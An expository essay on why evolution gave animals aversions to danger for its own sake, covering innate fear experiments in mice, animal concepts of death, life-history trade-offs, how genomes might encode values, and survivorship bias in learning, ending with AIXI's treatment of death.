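# Why evolution made animals avoid danger for its own sake, and whether AI systems need the same

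## The puzzle: why care about anything except offspring?

Most animals avoid the things that kill them. They run from predators, struggle for air, pull away from heat and refuse bitter food. Evolutionary biologists explain that ancestors that avoided such things left more descendants, which inherited the habit. This does not settle whether an animal dislikes danger itself or wants something else, such as young, and works out that danger would get in the way. Biologists and economists have asked why evolution produced so many creatures with likes and dislikes of their own and so few, if any, that care only about reproducing. Computer scientists face a similar question when they decide what to reward in an artificial system.

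A rabbit feeding in a field sees a shadow spread quickly over the grass and bolts for its burrow. Perhaps it simply dislikes such shadows. Or perhaps it wants more litters and infers that the shadow probably belongs to a hawk, which could kill it before it has them. Both explanations predict that the rabbit will bolt, but they differ about a rabbit that knows it can have no more litters. If it ran only for the sake of future litters, it would stay put. Neutered pet rabbits do still bolt, but this is weak evidence against the second explanation, since a neutered rabbit presumably doesn't know that it is sterile.

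### Terminal and instrumental aversions

An animal's aversion is *terminal* when it avoids something for its own sake, and *instrumental* when it avoids something that would prevent it from getting something else it wants. Motives often form chains. A dog may avoid a wire fence because the fence gives shocks, and avoid shocks because they hurt, but have no further reason for avoiding pain. Its aversion to the fence is instrumental, and its aversion to pain is terminal.

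*Fitness* is an animal's expected contribution of offspring, or of copies of its genes, to later generations. The contribution is "expected" because chance affects individuals. Lightning may kill a watchful rabbit before it breeds, yet rabbits with the same inherited makeup can still do well on average. The definition includes gene copies because an animal can also pass on its genes through relatives. A worker honeybee usually has no young, but she contributes by helping her mother raise sisters, who share many of her genes.

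A *danger cue* is a sign an animal can perceive that accompanied danger in its ancestors' past, such as a fast-growing shadow or rising carbon dioxide in a blocked burrow. The shadow itself is harmless. Whether animals avoid death itself or only such cues is a separate question from whether the avoidance is terminal.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) use these terms differently in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They call survival up to the point of replication the "terminal goal" of a living thing, and bodily regulation, such as holding temperature and acidity within bounds, its "instrumental goals". They classify goals by what each does for the evolutionary process, whereas the definitions above classify motives by whether the animal pursues something for its own sake. A cold mouse that seeks warmth for its own sake therefore has an instrumental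 goal in Hamidi and Deacon's sense but a terminal motive in the sense that matters for the puzzle.

### Reflexes, innate rewards and values

A *reflex* is an inherited link from a cue to an action, with no evaluation of outcomes in between. A rabbit blinks at a puff of air whether or not blinking does any good, and it need not regard air puffs as bad to do so. So a reflex is not yet a value. If the rabbit's bolt from the shadow is a pure reflex, the rabbit has no motive, and both explanations of its motive are wrong.

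An *innate reward* is an inherited signal that makes an event good or bad for the animal and from which it learns how to act. The term also covers punishments. When a puppy touches its nose to a hot stove, it jerks back by reflex. The pain is a negative innate reward, and over the following days the puppy learns from it to walk around the stove. The puppy has to learn this because it inherited a signal that burns are bad, but no movement for walking around stoves.

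*Planning* means choosing an action by predicting its consequences with a model of the world. A monkey is planning when it reaches an unfamiliar gap between branches, foresees a fall and goes round by the trunk. Besides the model, it needs a standing preference for not falling that it can apply to a gap it has never seen. This preference is a value in the full sense, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", criteria by which an agent ranks its options.

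One of Heylighen's examples shows how easily reflexes, innate rewards and values can be confused. He takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell the idea of a "vicarious selector", a mechanism inside the animal that stands in for natural selection by eliminating bad actions before they can kill. An animal bites a bitter berry, spits it out and so escapes poisoning. Any of the three mechanisms could explain the spitting. If the animal keeps picking berries from the same bush and spitting them out, a reflex is enough to explain its behavior. If it learns to leave that bush alone, bitterness is working as an innate reward. If it will also walk further, or give up something sweet, to avoid a bitter meal that it only foresees, it has a value. Heylighen's term covers all three, which is fine for his purposes but too broad for explaining terminal aversions.

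A utility function cannot show whether an animal has preferences or only reflexes. Economists use such a function to assign a number to each outcome, and they assume that the agent picks whatever has the highest expected number. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) define a utility function that equals 1 if the agent performs the action that is best for its fitness, given everything relevant to the situation, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function is, as they point out, a hard-wired automaton, so any reflex can be described as a preference. They do not use the automaton as a model of humans, because humans keep drawing inferences and changing their choices accordingly. A more useful test for a preference is whether the animal switches to a different action when it learns that the new one serves the same end.

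*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) uses a small calculation to show how inheriting actions differs from inheriting values. Suppose an animal meets N kinds of food, always two at a time, and should take the better one. It could inherit a separate instruction for every pair, or N(N − 1)/2 instructions. Or it could inherit a number for each food, plus some machinery for comparing two numbers. With three foods, it needs three instructions or three numbers. With ten foods it needs 45 instructions or ten numbers, and with a hundred it needs 4,950 instructions or a hundred numbers. Which method takes fewer resources depends on how much each instruction, each number and the machinery require, but the number of instructions grows far faster as foods are added. A rabbit with one kind of shadow to fear and one burrow to run to may need only an instruction.

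### Innate does not mean terminal

"Innate" describes an aversion's origin, while "terminal" describes its role in the animal's motives. Writers often conflate the two. In a May 2012 outline of their work, Rayo and Robson pair "innate" with "primary", their word for things desired as ends, and "conditioned" with "secondary", their word for means. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes a looser version of the same division, in which primary rewards come from the genome and secondary rewards depend heavily on the environment but are constrained by the primary ones.

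Things we learn to value are often, though not always, things we value only as a means to something else. Money is the standard example. Jeremy Bentham included wealth in his 26 categories of simple pleasures and pains, but Rayo and Robson remark that even he ended up defending its inclusion by what money could buy.

But a terminal aversion can be learned. Someone who was violently sick after eating oysters may find the taste revolting for years, even after a doctor explains that a virus, not the oysters, was to blame. The disgust no longer depends on a belief about what oysters do. Monkeys' fear of snakes is a less certain example. According to experiments that Rayo and Robson cite, monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes but readily acquire one by watching another monkey act afraid. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way, so the fear of snakes is learned but relies on an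 inherited readiness. The experiments don't show whether this fear is terminal, because the watching monkey may have come to dislike snakes in themselves or may have concluded that snakes do harm.

In principle, an animal could instead be born knowing that hawks kill and wanting only to have young. It would then avoid hawks only as a means to having young. Rayo and Robson consider this kind of inborn knowledge in humans and dismiss it as unrealistic.

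### In what sense selection designs a motive

Selection produced the rabbit's fear without foresight, so when biologists say that selection "designed" it, the word is misleading if taken literally. Suppose a population contains two inherited types, rabbits that bolt at shadows and rabbits that don't, and that young take after their parents. Suppose also that bolters leave on average 2 per cent more surviving young. If one rabbit in a thousand bolts at first, bolters will make up half the population after about 350 generations and nearly all of it some time later. No rabbit needs to think about descendants for this to happen, and the bolting type would spread just the same whether its members bolted because of a reflex, a dislike or reasoning.

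Rayo and Robson write of "mother nature" choosing a utility function for each individual, but they say this is a metaphor for the long-run result of trial and error, a process they do not model. *Adaptation executors*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes evolution as "a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce". The page gives taste as an example. The human taste for calories spread when calories were scarce, and it persists even in people who now eat too many calories and too few micronutrients. If taste buds served fitness directly, these people would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers nasty.

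In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from a numerical reward, an engineer supplies the reward function, as Hamidi and Deacon note. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with the point that nature, however, defines no reward function for living things, so evolution must have produced some kind of preference in the organisms themselves.

### The puzzle

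Rabbits fear shadows because the fear kept their ancestors alive, but this doesn't fully explain why evolution made animals care about anything except offspring. Rayo and Robson start from the same idea about food. Eating raises fitness, so evolved creatures should value food according to how much it contributes. They find a serious problem with this. A rational creature that wanted only offspring would also value food, purely as a means, and would eat whenever eating led to more or healthier young. (Rayo and Robson adjust their count of offspring for quality.) Food's contribution to fitness therefore doesn't explain why people care about food in itself.

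The same question applies to safety. A rational rabbit that wanted only offspring would still run from hawks. The usefulness of running explains why a rabbit should avoid hawks, but not why it should value avoiding them for its own sake.

Terminal preferences also have a disadvantage, because a creature that values food in itself will sometimes accept fewer offspring in exchange for more food. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as prima facie evidence that people make this kind of trade. The rabbit that dislikes shadows loses grazing time whenever a crow flies over. A perfectly informed reasoner devoted to offspring would avoid both losses, and Rayo and Robson grant that a utility function consisting of offspring alone would be optimal for a fully informed individual. Real animals must therefore fall short of that ideal in some way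 that makes other preferences worth having, and the candidate answers are proposals about what the shortfall is.

Wanting offspring would itself be a terminal preference, so the puzzle is why animals have so many such preferences, and why it is doubtful that wanting offspring is one of them. Rayo and Robson mention a modern list for humans that includes food, prestige, temperature, a view and sex. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to AI researchers who had argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general, argues that reproduction is not a primary reinforcer for the individual organism. It argues that the innate goals are things like satisfying hunger, thirst and sexual desire, and that reproduction results from pursuing them. Devotion to the children one has is different from wanting as many descendants as possible, which is what the imaginary rational creature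 would need, so this claim may be less at odds with parental devotion than it sounds.

Robson argues that preferences came before high intelligence, since reward centres sit in evolutionarily ancient parts of the brain while deliberate decision-making relies on frontal regions that expanded much later. The question can therefore fairly be criticised for imagining a rational animal with no taste for food and asking why one would be added, because no such animal ever existed. But we still have to explain why the old likes and dislikes kept their force once animals could reason, when a single desire for offspring could in principle have replaced them.

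### The candidate answers

Five answers are on offer, and they do not all explain the same thing.

An animal cannot learn from its own death to avoid what killed it. This suggests that some protection has to exist beforehand, though a reflex might work as well as a dislike. Danger also tends to leave too little time for deliberation, which favours reflexes, and a reflex involves no aversion. A rabbit that fails to flee from a hawk can lose every future litter, whereas fleeing needlessly from a crow loses it only a mouthful of food. This difference favours responses that err towards flight, whether they are reflexes or strong innate punishments.

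Rayo and Robson's own answer is that inherited preferences give an animal information it lacks. Past generations met dangers and foods that the animal has not yet met, and it can inherit preferences shaped by their experience and apply them to local conditions. This explains innate rewards and fairly specific values, such as a liking for food. Finally, animals have a limited ability to plan. A rabbit cannot work out how a step to the left will affect how many grandchildren it has, so it may do better to treat some nearer event, such as an injury, as bad in itself. Of the five answers, this one comes closest to explaining general values that guide choices in situations the animal has never met.

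An argument for one of these mechanisms is easy to mistake for an argument for another. For example, the need for speed may fully explain why a rabbit bolts from a hawk, but not why it would dislike hawks while sitting in its burrow with plenty of time to think.

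## What animals avoid, and how genes can encode it

Explanations of why evolution gave animals an aversion to death usually assume that it did, but a rabbit that bolts from a spreading shadow might only be avoiding spreading shadows. In the best-studied cases, a fairly simple cue sets off an inherited defence, even when the animal is in no danger.

### Four inherited defences

Laboratory mice live indoors, where no hawk has ever attacked them. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* credits Yilmaz and Meister with a test in which a mouse explores a box while a dark disc grows quickly on a screen, like the outline of a diving bird. The mouse usually runs or freezes. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* describes 58 adult male mice that had never seen the disc. When it expanded three times in three seconds, the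 mice either ran and then froze or froze at once.

These mice had never seen the disc before, but they were adults and had presumably seen a keeper's hand come down from above. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out every kind of learning, though it makes it very unlikely that the mice had learned about birds of prey. Researchers have also used the looming test on zebrafish and locusts, which grow up in very different conditions from caged mice.

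Whether mice flee depends on where the disc appears in their visual field as well as what it looks like. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled from an overhead disc in 42 of 56 trials (75 per cent). When the same disc grew on a screen beside them, they fled in 36 of 68 trials (53 per cent), and they set off later and ran more slowly. Perhaps it is better to pause before running from a threat at ground level.

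Rodents also have inherited responses to the smell of predators. Laboratory mice that have never met a fox avoid a compound found in fox droppings, or freeze when they smell it. Ko and Reiko Kobayakawa and their colleagues engineered mice that lacked the smell-sensing cells in the upper part of the nose. These mice could still smell the compound, and could learn to avoid an odour that came with something unpleasant, but they had lost their inherited fear of the fox smell. That fear therefore depends on the missing cells. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review of research on rodents, reports that mice seem to freeze more at an overhead disc than at a predator's odour, and suggests that freezing may help them avoid being noticed by birds that hunt by sight.

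Carbon dioxide is a cue for suffocation. It builds up in a blocked burrow as the animal breathes, and it makes the blood and brain more acidic. Mice freeze when experimenters add enough of it to their air, even if they have never been short of breath. Adam Ziemann, John Wemmie and their colleagues found that mice without a certain acid-sensing protein froze much less. In humans, too, the urge to breathe comes mainly from rising carbon dioxide and much less from a lack of oxygen. Someone who walks into a room full of nitrogen keeps breathing out carbon dioxide normally, so they may pass out and die without feeling suffocated.

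Pain begins in nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure and the chemicals that damaged cells release. A fruit fly larva rolls like a corkscrew when a hot probe touches it, and it needs no practice to do this. Larvae with a mutation in a single gene, called *painless*, respond much more slowly or not at all. The roll probably helps the larva defend itself against parasitic wasps, which pierce its skin to lay their eggs.

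None of these experiments shows that the animal dislikes the cue. The larva's roll could be a pure reflex, and so could a mouse's first dash from the disc. Better evidence comes from what animals learn and what they give up. Rats that enter a chamber for sweet food will abandon it as carbon dioxide rises, which suggests the gas works as a negative innate reward. The disc can also serve as a punishment. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* describes mice learning fear without pain, with the disc in place of the usual electric shock.

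Human fears show a similar pattern. Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, points out that people tend to develop fears of snakes, spiders, darkness, heights and strangers, which were presumably dangerous to our ancestors. He was criticising terror management theory, which traces much of human behaviour to the fear of death. If evolution had given us one general fear of dying, he would have expected our anxieties to be less tied to particular dangers.

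### Whether any animal has a concept of death

An animal with no idea of death could still have terminal aversions to pain and looming shadows, but it couldn't dislike death as such. In *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, the philosopher Susana Monsó (2019) asks how researchers could find out which animals have the idea. She defines a *minimal concept of death*, which an animal has if it can classify some dead individuals as dead with some reliability. To do this, it must expect individuals of that kind to do what living ones do, notice that a dead one does none of these things, and treat the loss as irreversible.

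The full concept of death that developmental psychologists look for in children also includes the ideas that all living things die, that death has causes, that nobody can put it off forever, that its timing is unpredictable and that the child will die too. Monsó doesn't require these of animals. In her view, an animal can understand what has happened to a dead companion while believing that such things happen at random and only to some individuals.

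Because this standard is so low, Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020), in *Death is common, so is understanding it*, expect the concept of death to be fairly widespread. Many animals can tell living things from objects, form expectations about how their neighbours behave and revise those expectations when they turn out wrong. They also need experience of death and a motive for attending to it, such as attachment, curiosity or hunger. Large predators are therefore good candidates, even if they live alone. Ants probably aren't good candidates, because although they carry corpses out of the nest, certain fatty acids are enough to trigger this behaviour.

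Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró hold that animals learn the concept of death and aren't born with it. They also hold that the minimal concept doesn't, on its own, allow an animal to predict anything about its own future. A lion may understand that a gazelle is dead without ever having considered that lions die. They also cite Ajit Varki's argument that selection probably worked against knowledge of death's inevitability, because the fear it caused would have lowered fitness.

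Other researchers doubt that even the minimal concept is needed to explain what animals do. *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* (Avilés de Diego, Dal Pesco and Fischer, 2026) draws on twelve years of observation in Senegal. Baboons attended to the corpses of 22 of the 64 infants that died in their first year and whose age at death was known. They carried all 22, for between a few hours and five days. In six cases a baboon, usually the mother, ate part of the corpse. The researchers saw no signs of distress. They propose that the behaviour is "cue-driven, rather than concept-driven": a mother responds to the corpse's infant-like features, and then to its food-like features as it decays.

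They concede that they can't refute the idea that baboons understand death, but argue that nothing in the behaviour requires it. That is a reasonable rule for interpreting data, but the baboons' calm is weak evidence either way, since an animal may know that another is dead and not mind. If a baboon had stopped classifying a corpse as an infant, we might also expect it to eat the corpse it had groomed the day before. Observations of Barbary macaques are more telling. Mothers in an outdoor enclosure stayed silent while they could carry their dead infants and gave long contact calls once someone had taken the bodies away, so the separation seems to have caused their distress.

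*Responses to dying and dead adult companions*, a report on Japanese macaques, describes a low-ranking male who sat within two metres of the body of a higher-ranking male he had always avoided in life. The report suggests that monkeys regard a completely motionless companion as "highly anomalous", which may be a step towards an awareness of death.

Irreversibility is the harder half of the minimal concept of death. Monsó says that an animal grasps it when it reclassifies a companion from individuals that should act alive to those that should not. Thomason and Allen (2026) reply in *Susana Monsó's Playing Possum*, a review of her 2024 book, that an animal could presumably move the companion back. A dolphin that holds up an ailing dolphin until it recovers must do something like this. So reclassifying a companion doesn't show that the animal takes the change to be permanent. Thomason and Allen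 still think her examples justify further research.

Osuna-Mascaró and Monsó have since helped to test one part of the concept in the laboratory. In *Sensitivity to permanent non-functionality in Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)*, Osuna-Mascaró, Rovegno and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen cockatoos a touchscreen with a round button that delivered a piece of nut. The button appeared against different backgrounds. At some point in each session, one background flashed red, and the button then stopped working against that background but still worked against the others. A bird that understood this would press an arrow to skip that screen. Each bird had up to fifty sessions, with two new backgrounds in each.

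If the birds had ignored the change, they would have pressed the arrow first in about 8.5 per cent of these trials. They did much better and improved with practice. They had more trouble when a failed background returned without the flash, choosing correctly about 32 per cent of the time for the first background to fail in a session and about 50 per cent for the second. The researchers accept that ordinary associative learning could explain the results. "Permanent" here also meant only until the session ended, and giving up on a button falls far short of understanding death.

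Knowing that it will die would require still more of an animal. Thomason and Allen report that Monsó considers whether animals know they are mortal and concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say. Monsó argues that an opossum's trick of playing dead works because of what predators understand about death. The opossum only has to inherit the behavior and need not know what it is imitating.

### Why selection does not favour survival at any price

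Even if animals had a concept of death, selection would not have favoured avoiding it above all else, because, as Buss puts it, survival matters in evolution only to the extent that it promotes reproduction.

A little algebra makes this exact. Suppose an animal will gain *b* offspring from its present breeding attempt. It has a probability *s* of surviving to breed again, and if it survives it can expect *V* more offspring. Its expected number of offspring from now on is

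*b* + *sV*.

Now suppose that some risky act adds Δ*b* offspring now but lowers the chance of survival by Δ*s*. Selection favours the act when

Δ*b* > *V*Δ*s*.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from the danger, measured in offspring, and depends on how much reproduction the animal still has ahead of it. For example, suppose a bird can drive a crow from her nest, which saves half a chick on average but adds 5 percentage points to her risk of death. If she can expect four more chicks in later years, the added risk loses her 0.2 chicks on average, so she should attack. If she can expect twelve, it loses her 0.6, so she should keep away.

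A Pacific salmon is an extreme case. It stops feeding as it returns to its river, swims upstream on its reserves, spawns and dies soon afterwards. Its chance of reaching the sea and returning again would be very small, so *V* is small and the fish leaves more offspring by putting all its energy into one spawning. Some Atlantic salmon, by contrast, survive and spawn a second time.

For a worker honeybee, *b* and *V* have to include what she contributes through her relatives. In summer she has only a few weeks of work left. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears out part of her abdomen, which kills her. The colony loses one worker but may save its brood and its queen. Parents of many species also take risks that an animal concerned only with its own survival would avoid. A plover may draw a fox away from its nest and towards itself by fluttering along the ground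 as if its wing were broken.

Mating can also justify risks. Buss's example is the peacock, whose plumage takes energy to grow and attracts predators but also attracts mates. He argues that men's competitive risk-taking evolved for a similar reason, citing the fact that men died on average seven years earlier than women. That gap is weaker evidence than the peacock's tail, because smoking and dangerous work also contribute to it.

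Animals may still have an aversion to death. A salmon swimming upstream darts away from a bear. The salmon could have a strong aversion to dying and an even stronger drive to spawn, or it could have no aversion to dying and merely dislike large moving shapes. The algebra does rule out selection producing an aversion so strong that nothing outweighs it. It also suggests that selection would favor adjustable aversions, so that an animal takes more risks when it has eggs to protect or little breeding left to do.

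### Can a genome encode a fear of death?

Even if a fear of death itself would have raised fitness within these limits, genes would still have to build it. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes probably can't do so directly.

He starts from the claim that most of the human cortex probably begins life without any built-in concepts. Each person learns the concept of death as part of a model of the world, and where the concept is located and how neurons represent it differ from person to person. To make someone afraid of death directly, the genome would have to specify a circuit that activates only when the person thinks about death. But the genome is fixed before the concept exists, so it cannot specify where the circuit should connect.

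The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, by contrast, develop in predictable places. Genes can therefore wire a detector to them that responds to a simple pattern, such as a cute face or, for mice, a dark disc that grows overhead. Turner came to the problem from AI, where engineers who wanted a system to value trees would face the same difficulty, because they couldn't know before training where in its network the concept of a tree would end up.

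Turner cites people blind from birth in response to the objection that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone. The brains of people born blind divide up their functions very differently from those of sighted people. If caring about others depended on a circuit wired to a standard location for the concept of a person, that circuit should fail in people born blind, yet they care about others as much as anyone.

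In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that genes can build a trait without detecting the finished trait. Spines and hearts evolved because genetic variants produced slightly different bodies, and the variants that worked better became more common. Miller argues that our inability to imagine how genes could build an abstract fear of death is no evidence that they can't.

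He adds that an animal's body can be adapted to avoid death even if the animal has no concept of death. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. Many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads, which let them see almost all the way round, and pupils suited to scanning the horizon. In a related essay, *EA's brain-over-body bias, and the embodied value problem*, Miller describes such adaptations as carrying values of their own.

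Turner and Miller disagree less than they seem to. Turner accepts that selection shapes animals to avoid what kills them, and his claim concerns only a circuit tied to the thought of death. A spider's rear eyes help it stay alive without giving it a desire to live. The comparison with the spine also misses Turner's point, because genes guide the growth of a spine from the start, whereas they would have to locate the concept of death after experience had formed it. But Miller is right that the difficulty of this task doesn't prove it impossible. Turner first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts of death, then moved to 8 per cent, then to 3, and in October 2024 to 30. The last change followed the invention of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a neural network learns about a topic to a chosen part of the network. If engineers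 can do this, genes might do something similar with the cortex.

Jacob Cannell, another AI researcher, thinks that genes don't need to encode the fear of death. He argues that humans learn the concept of death from their culture and are immediately terrified by it, because our main drive is for *empowerment*, the ability to affect what happens, and death takes that ability away. He allows for some innate fears, such as the fear of heights, but notes that babies show little fear of most things that could kill them.

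Miller finds this hard to reconcile with the many other vertebrates that avoid predators and accidents without any culture to teach them. Cannell replies that he means the abstract fear of death, which those animals may not have. This removes the contradiction but limits his theory to creatures that can learn what death is. The fear he describes is also instrumental, since death is bad only because it ends empowerment. The weakest part of his theory is that it assumes a general drive for empowerment, which would itself need an evolutionary explanation.

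The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposes how genes could influence learned concepts without locating those concepts in the brain. In his account, older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, contain crude innate detectors. When a detector fires, it produces an immediate reaction and sends a training signal to the parts of the brain that learn. Those parts then learn to predict the firing from whatever was happening just before it.

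Suppose a child feels something scuttle over her foot in the cellar. An innate detector for scuttling movements fires and she jumps. Her brain links the alarm to what she was seeing and thinking, which included the cellar and perhaps the idea of a spider. After a few such scares, just thinking about spiders in the cellar makes her uneasy. Her genes supplied the detector and a rule for learning from it, without having to specify where in her brain the concept of a spider would be.

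This arrangement also needs far less genetic information. A commenter on Miller's post guesses that describing our inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. The commenter adds that humans have about 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion connections between brain cells. These are rough guesses, and genes can build complicated structures by reusing simple instructions, but they show why a few detectors and a learning rule are an attractive explanation.

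Byrnes's account fits the mice that learn fear from a looming disc. It also fits the monkeys that readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers, if they have a crude detector for snake-like things. Fears learned this way may not match real dangers. If the child's detector also fires at dry leaves blowing across the floor, she may learn to dislike a safe cellar.

### What a terminal aversion to death can mean

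For most animals, "terminal death aversion" can't mean an inherited dislike of the thought "I will die". Many of them probably never have that thought, and if some do, it is unclear how their genes could target it. The term also can't mean a preference for survival over everything else.

An animal may avoid several danger cues for their own sake. Pain and the feeling of suffocation are the most convincing examples, because animals learn from them and will give up other things they value to end them. Animals can also learn to avoid places, sounds and other animals. They will avoid some of these for their own sake and others only to avoid something else.

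Inherited aversions to cues of danger lead to different behavior from an aversion to death itself when a cue appears without danger, or danger without a cue. An animal with these inherited aversions will tend to flee a harmless disc overhead and stay calm in a room full of nitrogen, whereas an animal that wanted not to die, and knew enough, would do the opposite. Apes, elephants and some other animals might still come to fear death itself by learning what it is and connecting it with pain or loss, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

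## Why an animal cannot learn from its own death

Animals learn to avoid many things from experience. A rabbit can learn which gap in a hedge has thorns, and a rat that falls ill after eating a new bait will leave that bait alone. In principle, a rabbit could also start life indifferent to spreading shadows and learn that they can mean a hawk. The usual explanation of why it doesn't is that it would often die finding out. This is true, but people sometimes draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

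### What trial and error requires

To learn from experience, an animal has to act, register the result as good or bad, and survive to act differently next time. If a hawk kills a rabbit, the rabbit cannot learn from what it did, because it will never face the choice again.

A simple rule from reinforcement learning shows what goes wrong. Suppose a rabbit keeps an estimate *Q* of how good it is to feed in a certain clover patch. After each visit, which has some outcome *r*, the rabbit replaces *Q* with

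*Q* + α(*r* − *Q*),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. Let a meal of clover count as *r* = 1, and suppose that a fox kills the rabbit on one visit in ten. After each visit it survives, *Q* moves closer to 1. After the visit that kills it, there is no rabbit left to lower *Q*. So every living rabbit that has fed there often has a *Q* close to 1, just as it would if there were no fox. If the fox killed on every second visit, fewer rabbits would be alive, but their estimates would be heading for the same value.

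Unlike a rabbit, a program that learns a video game can learn from dying, because its designers restart it after each lost life and let it keep what it has learned.

### Injury as a teacher

Many dangers hurt before they kill. A rabbit that escapes with a torn ear can learn to stay out of the clover where a fox bit it, but only if the bite counts as a bad outcome. If the bite had a reward *r* of 0, the rabbit would learn only that this visit brought no food. To learn more than that, the rabbit needs the bite to have a negative value, which the learning rule doesn't supply.

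A rabbit that cared only about food might learn to avoid injury because it eats less when wounded. Its aversion to injury would then be instrumental, a means of getting food. But the lost meals come hours or days after a bite, which makes the connection hard to learn, and the rabbit would still need an innate liking for food in order to learn it.

In mice, some of the inherited signal passes through a group of nerve cells in the brainstem, called CGRP neurons after a molecule they make. *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning* describes mice that received a mild foot shock together with a cue. When the researchers silenced the CGRP neurons only during the shock, the mice showed less fear of the cue a day later, so they had learned less from the same shock.

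In *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, mice heard a tone paired with a disc expanding overhead instead of a shock. After five pairings, but not after one or two, they froze at the tone alone, even in a different box. When the researchers silenced the CGRP neurons, the mice still froze at the disc but did not learn to fear the tone, so freezing at the disc doesn't require the signal from which mice learn.

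The experiment also suggests how mice, which can't learn from their own deaths, can learn about hawks without even getting hurt. A hawk that misses does no damage, so a mouse that minded only wounds would learn nothing from the attack. If the mouse also minds the shadow itself, which tends to come just before death, it can learn to avoid the place where the hawk struck or the sound that came before the attack.

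### What a survivor should conclude

The rabbit in the clover never considered that there might be a fox. A better reasoner would consider this possibility from the start and weigh it against the evidence, but it would still have trouble.

Suppose an animal meets an unfamiliar kind of bird and gives equal odds to two hypotheses. Either the bird is harmless, or it kills one time in ten. If the bird is harmless, the animal is certain to survive *n* encounters. If it is deadly, the chance of surviving them all is 0.9ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, an animal that has survived *n* encounters should believe that the bird is harmless with probability

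1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

| Encounters survived | Belief that the bird is harmless | Animals still alive if it is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 20 | 89% | 12% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

An animal's survival is evidence that the bird is harmless, even though the animal could never have observed anything else. Imagine 1,000 animals in a region where the bird is harmless and 1,000 in a region where it is deadly. After ten encounters each, all 1,000 are alive in the harmless region and about 349 in the deadly one. Of these 1,349 survivors, 74 per cent live where the bird is harmless. A survivor that doesn't know which region it is in should therefore be 74 per cent confident that the bird is harmless. If all the survivors reason like this, their confidence will match the facts on average.

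But a lineage that lives in the deadly region doesn't benefit from this average. All its members face the same bird, so the survivors all err in the same direction, and those that have met the bird most often are the most mistaken. Anyone who could count the 651 deaths could tell that the bird is dangerous, but each survivor has only its own history to go on.

The mistake can change what the animal does. Suppose that feeding near the bird is worth 0.15 offspring and that an animal that stays alive can expect four more. At even odds, it estimates a 5 per cent chance of death, an expected loss of 0.2 offspring, so it keeps away. Now suppose that a drought forces it past the bird ten times and it survives. Its estimate falls to 2.6 per cent and the expected loss to about 0.1, so it starts feeding there, even though the true expected loss is 0.4.

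A strong inherited suspicion would prevent most of this. If the animal began 99 per cent sure that the bird was deadly, it would need to survive about 44 encounters before it thought the bird was equally likely to be harmless or deadly. If the bird was deadly, only about one animal in a hundred would live that long. That matches the animal's initial 1 per cent belief that the bird was harmless, because the evidence for safety is exactly as strong as survival was unlikely. Enough inherited suspicion can therefore make misplaced confidence arbitrarily rare, but the animals will also avoid harmless birds for a long time.

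But an inherited suspicion is a belief, like inborn knowledge that hawks kill, and an animal that wanted only offspring could have it too. So the fact that animals can't learn from their own deaths doesn't explain why evolution protects them with a dislike of danger rather than a belief about it.

Mice seem to grow less afraid of a shadow that never hurts them, at least for a while. In the experiments with the tone and the disc, mice that saw a burst of five looming shadows every two minutes froze less after the seventh burst. Other mice that saw the shadows over five days showed no substantial decline in fear. The fear may recover between sessions, which would keep a mouse from concluding that a danger is harmless because it has survived it so far, but the mice in the five-day test may simply have seen too few shadows.

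### AIXI's growing confidence

A more intelligent animal would have the same problem, because it would still lack data. AIXI, an idealized mathematical reasoner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is about as intelligent as possible. It has unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it, but mathematicians can prove theorems about how it would behave.

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as percepts come in and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward.

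Some of the programs eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. The probabilities such a program gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed treating the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. For example, if a program gives the agent a 60 per cent chance of seeing grass next and a 30 per cent chance of seeing water, the remaining 10 per cent is its chance of death.

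Every risky environment has a deathless twin, in which the same probabilities are scaled up until they add to 1. In the example, the twin's probabilities are 66.7 per cent for grass and 33.3 per cent for water. If the agent sees grass, which was more probable in the twin, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to its twin, by 60/66.7, or 0.9. Seeing water gives the same factor, as in the case of the animal and the bird.

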